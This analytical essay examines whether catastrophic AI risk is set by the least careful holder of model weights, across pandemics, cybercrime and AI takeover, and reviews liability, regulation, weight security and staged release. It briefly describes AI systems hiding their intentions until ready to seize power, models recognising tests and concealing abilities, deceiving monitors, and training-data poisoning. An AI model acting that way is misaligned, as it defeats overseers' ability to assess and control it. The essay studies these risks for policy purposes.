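The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not endanger anyone's life. Whether a similar lapse by a less careful holder could end in catastrophe depends on the kind of harm. A single person could start a pandemic. By contrast, criminals who break into computers usually damage one victim at a time, and an AI system that tried to seize power would have to overcome governments and other people's AI systems.

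### Pandemics

A contagious virus spreads on its own, so one release can be enough to cause a pandemic, and other holders cannot undo it by being careful. An engineered pandemic therefore comes close to fitting the weakest-link rule.

The least careful holder determines the risk of an engineered pandemic only if its model can supply whatever the holder lacks to make the pathogen, such as advice on why an experiment keeps failing. The pathogen must also spread faster than vaccines and quarantines can contain it. Finally, there must be hardly any other holders as dangerous, because otherwise the risk depends mainly on how many of them there are.

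Past attackers rarely got that far. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and that most of the classic weapons, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. This record is reassuring about people who worked without AI, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could do with the expert advice a model might give them.

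People who want to cause a pandemic also seem to be rare. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might soon surpass humans, has said he would worry much more about open-weight models if someone convinced him that ten groups would love to build a pandemic virus and lacked only the knowledge an AI could provide. If ten such groups existed and each had a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be about 18%. Stopping one group would lower it only to about 17%. The weakest-link claim would put the risk at 2%, so it is accurate for pandemics only if almost nobody both wants to cause one and is able to.

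### Cyberattacks

Most cyberattacks harm one organisation, so the damage adds up across many attackers. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, sell security technology or insure against breaches. Many reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October 2026 than a year earlier or at other times in 2026, according to *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026), a Chinese news report. The security company Wiz wrote in late November that successful attacks by AI agents had exploded within three weeks. These figures do not separate attackers who ran their own copy of a model from those who were customers of a hosted one.

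If 1,000 criminal groups each did $10 million of damage a year, the total would be $10 billion, and stopping any one group would prevent 0.1% of it. The total would depend far more on the number of groups and how many attacks each could carry out than on how reckless the worst group was.

One holder could do catastrophic damage alone if it found a flaw in something nearly everyone relies on and exploited it before anyone could repair it. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* describes a possible example from November. Unreleased Claude models found a new line of attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data even from quantum computers. A practical attack could expose private communications around the world, but this one would need a quantum computer and far too much computation to be useful. 南 reports that a group of 21 cryptographers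 concluded that it does not break the current US standards. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it, but a careless holder could have skipped that precaution.

Ordinary software comes closer to meeting the condition. When developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A holder with a few thousand dollars could therefore threaten many people at once, though only until the update reached them.

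Attacks on whole organisations still require separate work for each victim. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. The network was easy to attack because it had no active defenders and a deliberately planted route in. But even a low success rate is enough for a criminal who can try hundreds of badly defended companies.

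Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that governments no longer think they can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, much depends on how well other holders can defend themselves with the same models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

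### Takeover by AI systems

In a *takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over people against their will. How capable a system must be to do this depends on what opposes it, including other AI systems. The most capable holder is therefore usually the most dangerous, and a careless holder with last year's model matters less. A careless holder could cause a takeover only if its model were close enough to the frontier, and ran on enough chips, that nobody else could stop it.

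### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The least visible holders mostly depend on open-weight models, so they trail the frontier by at least the *capability lag* between open and closed models. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on some set of tests.

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of Epoch AI's index to cyber ability alone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis and counts the days between public releases.

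| Source and date | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
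| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Amazon's Ergo | 175 days at release |

The lag depends heavily on the test. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's code, it never managed to run commands of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

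It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its later figures suggest open models were catching up. But in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could widen to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips, and closed developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Closed models can also jump ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability when it came out.

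All these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers could access. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the leading holders are further ahead than the table shows.

### Why a lag postpones some dangers and prevents others

Some dangers begin once models reach a fixed level of ability. If a certain amount of expert help is enough to let a small group make a pandemic virus, that amount stays roughly the same however good the best models become. If a closed model reaches this level in January, an open-weight model four months behind reaches it in May, and one seven months behind reaches it in August. A longer lag only delays the release of an open-weight model with this ability, unless the developers that reach this level keep their weights private.

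The delay is useful only if people use it. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders to strengthen their systems with the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough to repair a good deal of software, but it is a short time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

An open-weight model may also cross a danger threshold well after its release, even if its developer releases no new weights. In early 2025, researchers found that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing open-weight model to reason at length before answering.

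For dangers that depend on relative strength, a steady lag between open and closed models can offer lasting protection, because the defenders' models improve too. The protection grows if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index. If both began improving four times as fast and the lag in months stayed the same, the gap would be 32 points, about the difference between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

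### What it costs to run a large open model

A careless holder also needs computing power, though how much depends on the harm. AISI's attempts on a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens each, as much text as hundreds of books. At the developers' advertised prices, such an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

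Advice on making a weapon would take far fewer tokens than this, so running costs offer almost no protection against a pandemic. They limit cybercrime somewhat more, because a gang has to pay for each attempt. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000, much less than a successful ransom can bring in.

A takeover would probably require a great many copies of a model working at once. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, renting the minimum of eight chips for Kimi K3 would cost about $350,000 a year, and renting the 64 that Moonshot recommends for serving many users would cost $2.8 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 14,000 times the quarterly rent for the 64 chips. A company or a state could close part of that gap, but a criminal gang could not.

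The cost of any given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, abilities that now require a rack of rented chips will soon be available on a home computer. This matters more for pandemics and cybercrime than for takeover, because the leading companies benefit from cheaper computing too.

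### Whether the leaders could stop a careless follower

Alexander thinks the takeover threat from open models is limited because closed models are ahead, by an estimated six months or so, and he expects that lead to last. If closed models are under control and an open one is dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have six months to warn people and prepare, and the defenders will still have the advantage afterwards. He adds that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier company could.

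His argument assumes that the leading companies can control their own models, which he says nobody currently knows how to do. If they fail, a takeover is likely to start with their models, which become dangerously capable first. A careless follower would be decisive only if the leaders kept control of their own models but could not, or would not, stop someone else's.

Critics of *AI 2027* think the scenario barely considers the serious possibility that a single careless holder could cause a catastrophe. In the scenario, a closed model of February 2028 can plan the creation of *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. The critics argue that if open models are a year behind, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. Some people would run it without safeguards, and a few might give it destructive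 goals, as the person behind ChaosGPT did. The critics doubt that a model that is terrifying inside a company with a safety team would be unimportant a year later in the hands of people without one.

Through 2027, Kokotajlo expects open models to be too weak to make a dangerous virus by themselves, and he thinks few groups would want one. After that, he expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that a year's lag makes a model irrelevant. With vast numbers of superintelligent systems, the leading governments would probably discover a terrorist group before it finished its weapon. Even if the group released mirror life, the governments would know how to stop it or limit the deaths. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in any of this.

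The critics object that such a defence would require surveillance of nearly everyone who runs a capable model, in every country. No government has such a system, and many people who fear AI catastrophes would fear it too. The critics add that AI models are already starting to help with biological weapons, while the superintelligent defenders do not exist.

Kokotajlo's answer is more convincing about takeover than about pandemics. A rogue AI system a year behind has to keep winning against stronger opponents, whereas a virus has to go undetected only once. His answer on pandemics also depends on whether models can reliably detect small groups making a virus before they can help such groups make one. If detection comes several years later, the least careful holders will have a dangerous ability for most of that period while the leaders have no defence. The recent lag figures are all shorter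 than the year the critics assumed, so the leaders would have even less time.

### Careless holders as an early warning

A reckless holder might fail before its models are strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and so alert everyone else. Alexander makes this argument about hacking and bioterrorism. In his view, people hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, even excessively, once a small one has happened. He would therefore put political effort into prevention only where the first warning would come too late.

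He thinks superintelligent AI is such a case, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Crime is different, because AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. He expects two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack to be enough for governments to ban open weights.

Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts happen once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that the year passes with no attempt, and so no warning. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. At two attempts a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%.

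Hacking gives far more frequent warnings, and Alexander thinks it would get people's attention by itself. The evidence from late 2026 is discouraging. After breaches rose in October, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 30 November the Canadian government said it might shut down some online services because of attackers using AI tools, 南 reports. Amazon published the weights of Ergo the next day. The damage did not stop these releases, though it may still be too small to provoke the reaction Alexander predicts.

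Even a strong reaction to the first disaster would prevent only later releases, because nobody could recall the model that caused it. If that model could already do something much worse, the warning would have come too late to prevent its release.

Warnings also become less informative as developers get better at removing obvious faults. ChaosGPT was a useful warning partly because it was so inept. A company that tests its models just enough to avoid embarrassment will catch the clumsy failures that would have alarmed the public, leaving the faults that are hardest to detect.

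### If the most careful developers are unsafe too

The search for the least careful holder assumes that the most careful ones are reasonably safe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, dispute this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examine five companies' safety frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, concentrating on those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they consider stronger than the rest.

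Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list particular dangers and test for them but never estimate the total risk. None of the companies' frameworks gives a level of remaining risk that the company would accept, or a way to calculate it. An estimate would have to include the chance that the company fails to think of a dangerous ability, or that its tests miss one. Tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, especially if the model can recognise the test and hide what it can do. Collman and colleagues contrast the companies with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

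They credit Anthropic with acknowledging some of the gaps. For example, it admitted that it had made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. But they argue that a poorly understood danger should be given a wide estimate, not left out. They also criticise Anthropic for dropping an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

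Collman and colleagues believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, the most likely outcome is disaster. If they are right, the gap between the best and worst developers matters less than it seems. If a careless developer had a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one had a 90% chance, replacing the careless developer with the careful one would make survival ten times as likely, but the remaining risk would still be one that nobody would accept from an airline or a power station. A policy aimed only at the careless developer would leave most of the danger in place.

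The review of the frameworks shows that the companies had not demonstrated that the risk was low. That is a serious failing, but it does not establish that the risk is that high. Collman and colleagues base their forecast of disaster on the general state of knowledge about AI, and many developers disagree with the forecast. Some of the frameworks have changed since the review, though Anthropic's later removal of its pledge to pause does little to address the criticism.

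Their argument is also mainly about superintelligence. A company may not know how to control a system far more intelligent than its staff and still be good at stopping its current customers from making a virus. On that risk, a developer that blocks such requests is still much safer than a holder that has removed the model's refusals.

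## Setting minimum standards or keeping the number of holders small

To reduce the danger from the least careful holder, governments and developers can either make it more careful or keep it from getting the weights.

For the ten organisations, the two approaches reduce risk by almost the same amount. The total risk falls from 5.9% to 1.0% a year if the one careless organisation becomes as careful as the other nine, and to 0.9% if it never gets the weights. But a government that imposes a standard has to know who the holder is and be able to punish it. A developer that keeps its weights private doesn't need to know who might misuse them, but it has to act before anyone gets a copy, and it shuts out careful people along with careless ones.

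### Liability and a standard of care

The law usually encourages people to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Under *strict liability*, a party pays no matter how careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, a court sets a standard of care, and a party pays only if it fell short. Varian's model explains why careful parties may match the least careful one. In that model, strict liability is not enough under the weakest-link rule, but a negligence rule can work.

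Suppose party 1 has to compensate party 2 in full whenever the system they share fails. Party 2 then loses nothing from a failure, so it makes no effort to prevent one. Under the total-effort rule, this does no harm if party 1 can prevent failures more cheaply, because party 1 should be doing all the work anyway. Under the weakest-link rule, safety depends on the lower of the two parties' efforts, which is now zero, so party 1's effort achieves nothing.

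Now let the court require each party to make the effort x* that is best for the two together. If party 2 complies, party 1 has no reason to do more than x*, since that would not raise the minimum. If party 1 does less, it bears both parties' losses from a failure, v₁ + v₂, but still pays only its own cost of effort, c₁. One more unit of effort then gains it:

(v₁ + v₂) × P′(x₁) − c₁

Here P′ is the rise in reliability from one more unit of effort. At x*, (v₁ + v₂) × P′ equals c₁ + c₂, the two parties' combined cost. Below x*, that product is larger because early effort achieves more than later effort, so party 1 gains by adding effort until it reaches the standard. Other equilibria remain, but Varian argues that a legal standard gives both parties an obvious level to settle on.

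### Holders that a lawsuit cannot reach

A court can't collect more than a party owns. Suppose each of the ten organisations would lose the same amount, L, in a failure, and a unit of care costs the tenth organisation L/2 and each of the others L/20. With the earlier formula for reliability, 1 − e^(−x), the best standard for the group is about 90%, but the tenth organisation would choose 50% if it owed the others nothing. Under a negligence rule, it would owe them 9L if it broke the standard and a failure followed, so it would comply. But if it could pay less than about 1.3L, breaking the standard would be cheaper than complying. It would choose 75% with assets of L, and 50% with none.

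Liability also depends on finding the holder and bringing it to court. The person behind ChaosGPT was anonymous, a criminal gang may live in a country that will not extradite its members, and a foreign government can often ignore the judgment. The prospect of paying damages will not deter a terrorist who wants a catastrophe.

Courts could instead hold the developer that published the weights liable, since it is usually easier to find and better able to pay. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that California, New York and three other states had sought to establish or extend developers' liability for what other people do with their models. It objects that developers of open models have no control over the copies, so they would face claims of unknown size with no clear way to comply. A negligence standard could partly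 answer this objection by covering only what a developer does control, such as whether it tested a version without refusals before publishing. Such a standard would make developers more careful about publishing but would not affect how carefully downloaders run the models they have.

### Whom the current rules cover

Rules that apply before harm occurs do not depend on collecting damages afterwards, but most current ones cover only large and well-known developers.

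The European Union's AI Act has the widest coverage of the three main examples. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* puts the Act's threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses a *systemic risk*, and requires its developer to test the model, protect it from attack and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues write that, because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, the code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. These duties do not apply to somebody who merely downloads a model and runs it at home. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

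Illinois signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, after similar laws in California and New York. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 these larger developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. Mondaq notes that the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so Chinese companies are not exempt, though the state might struggle to collect fines from them.

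A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage leaves several gaps. It covers only private developers, not governments. A smaller developer has to publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. Yet such a developer could easily cause the $1 billion of damage that the bill treats as catastrophic, and could not pay for it. A theft of weights has to be reported only once it has led to death, injury or catastrophic damage, so officials might not hear of a new holder until it was too late to stop that holder.

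Mondaq cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But a developer that reaches the same ability with less computing power stays outside the law. In a separate bill, drafters at the Illinois General Assembly wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

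The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers only its signatories, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. None of this is legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company could choose a lenient auditor.

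| Rules | Whom they cover | Force | Holders left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Law | People who only run a downloaded model; military and national security users |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Law, with the main duties from 2028 | People who only run a downloaded model; governments; developers below the thresholds |
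| White House accord | Six American companies | Voluntary | Everyone else |

The top four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed the accord, as did xAI, the only one of the three failing companies to sign. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Neither did Moonshot or Amazon, and both published the weights of strong models within about two months. Chinese developers are unlikely to join soon, since Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

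The accord covers nearly the right companies if the danger comes mainly from the most capable holders. OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest models, and their agents were behind the most serious known incidents. But the accord misses most of the least careful holders, which matters if they are the main source of danger.

American law could still change. As of 2 December there was no comprehensive federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers above 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). It would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and openness about risks, but on 19 November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter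 state laws stand. The bill would also let states make rules for people who deploy and use models, potentially including those who download them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

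### A thief can choose the worst-protected model

Laws can't make a thief handle a stolen model carefully, so it matters how well developers protect their weights. When several developers have similar models, a thief needs only one of them. Suppose a criminal group has a 1% chance of stealing a model from each of three developers and a 20% chance of stealing one from a fourth. The group will try the fourth, so its chance stays at 20% even if the other three cut their risk to 0.1%. If it tries all four, those cuts lower its chance of getting at least one model only from about 22% to about 20%.

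The developers' joint security depends almost entirely on whichever of them has the weakest security, so each has a reason to do no more than the others.

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights describes five security levels (SL), defined by the attackers each can usually stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets;
- SL3: organised criminals and disloyal staff;
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hackers;
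- SL5: the same states' highest-priority operations.

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) compared four developers' claims with what he thought they had achieved by August 2025.

| Developer | Its claim | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not against staff who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights | Adequate if true, but the exception is a serious gap because many attackers could hack a member of staff |
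| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | Believable, but too weak |
| xAI | Can stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Very implausible |

Stein-Perlman thought all four needed at least SL3, because criminals might steal a model and publish it. He relied on public statements, not inspections, and the companies may have improved since. But outsiders still have few better sources, and even the AI Safety Index does not grade this kind of security.

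Security against theft also protects only the abilities that people cannot already get by downloading an open-weight model. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the newest closed models, so a thief mainly gains the newest abilities that much earlier.

### Whom imperfect security keeps out

Security at SL3 would stop most criminals but not the most capable states. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether criminals are more dangerous than states once they have stolen a model. Suppose ten criminal groups and two states all want a model, and each criminal group that gets one has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year. The table shows the chance that at least one thief causes a catastrophe within a year, under three assumptions about the states.

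| Assumption about each state | All twelve steal the model | Only the two states do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate of 0.005 | 19% | 1% |
| Hazard rate of 0.005, and a 10% chance of leaking the model to all the criminals at once | 19% | 4% |
| Hazard rate of 0.1 | 33% | 18% |

Although partial security fails against the strongest attackers, it removes nearly all the risk if states are careful but less than half if they are reckless.

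The assumption that a state will handle a model carefully is more plausible for pandemics, because a government has a population to protect and does not want terrorists to have the same model. But Stein-Perlman points out that a sophisticated thief might sell the weights, publish them or store them badly, and that the companies avoid discussing this. A state that steals a model may also be less able to protect it than the developer was.

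Partial security does little to prevent a takeover, because the thieves who can get past SL3 are also the ones with enough computing power to attempt one. Stein-Perlman also argues that if a state can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer cannot slow down for safety without risking its lead. A theft could therefore make the original developer less careful too.

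*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers secure their models against very well-resourced attackers before AI agents can, with little human help, rapidly improve to the point where they could cause a catastrophe. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A stolen model of this kind might keep improving itself and become dangerous months after the theft. Slowing the spread of such models would also give developers time to establish safety practices before coordination became harder. Clymer and colleagues expect this level of security to take years to build. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic was the only company in August 2025 that said it wanted to protect its model weights from states, and it did not seem on course to do so in time.

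An attacker who can't steal a model might still sabotage it. A developer can restrict what leaves its network, but training requires enormous amounts of outside data, and the attacker could plant harmful examples in it. This would give the attacker some influence over the model's behaviour without making them a holder.

### Staged release and filtered training data

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers who want to publish weights match a model's openness to the risk found in testing. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to share at all.

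Each verified researcher who downloads the weights is a new holder and could leak them. If 500 researchers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak. A sandbox avoids this risk but limits what researchers can do. A licence offers much less protection than verification or a sandbox. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

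Staged release also needs a threshold that all developers share. Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025, when there was none. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. DeepSeek's model may still have been less useful for weapons, since general ability is not the same as danger, but nobody had applied the same test to both. Under the principle of conformity, well-meaning developers voluntarily stop relying on their own estimate alone. A binding threshold would require this of every developer.

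Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still protect against misuse after someone removes a model's refusals, which training the model to refuse cannot. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't provide instructions for making one. An attacker can teach it the missing material, but that takes some of the expertise that a novice hoped to get from the model.

A well-funded group could still do this, and an agent with a web browser could look up whatever was public. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because a model that writes software well has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws in software. Developers can also try to erase dangerous knowledge after training, which is called *machine unlearning*. Özcan and colleagues consider it promising but immature, since further training might bring the knowledge back.

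### The case against restriction

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have good evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Otherwise, it argues, everyone who wants a capable model will depend on a few large companies, a situation it calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 based on Meta's Llama. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own work without sending patients' data to an outside company, and an auditor can examine the model for hidden faults.

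Keeping the number of holders small also concentrates power in those few. Clymer and colleagues accept that proliferation might reduce this concentration and strengthen defences against misuse. They still favour caution with models that could rapidly reach catastrophic abilities, until someone shows that society can withstand the attacks such models make possible.

Defenders have their own reasons to want open models. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights argued that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers, CBS News reports. Hugging Face's trouble with closed models after the July attack supports this argument. A developer can meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the developer then chooses who gets access, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

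The commentary claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That was already doubtful in August 2025, when Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. A year later, the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3 made the claim even harder to defend.

The argument about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss, because there will be uncertainty about every new model. A government that wrongly delays a release can allow it later, but it cannot undo a release. This favours waiting for test results but does not justify a permanent ban, which could leave the same few companies in control for decades. The commentary would accept a requirement for outside testing before release, with the results shared with government institutes. Its main disagreement with Özcan and colleagues is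 therefore over how strong the evidence of danger must be before a developer has to withhold a model.

It also points out that safeguards on models are only one line of defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their customers. These precautions can work against anonymous holders, thieves and foreign groups that standards for developers don't reach.

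Tight security slows safety research, which is a drawback even for people who care only about preventing a catastrophe. Much of this research consists of experiments on the newest models, such as trying to make a model deceive its monitors. To protect the weights from states, a developer has to let fewer people use those models, approve experiments one by one and limit what data researchers can take away. It could give most of its researchers an older model instead, but they might then miss faults that appear only in the newest one.
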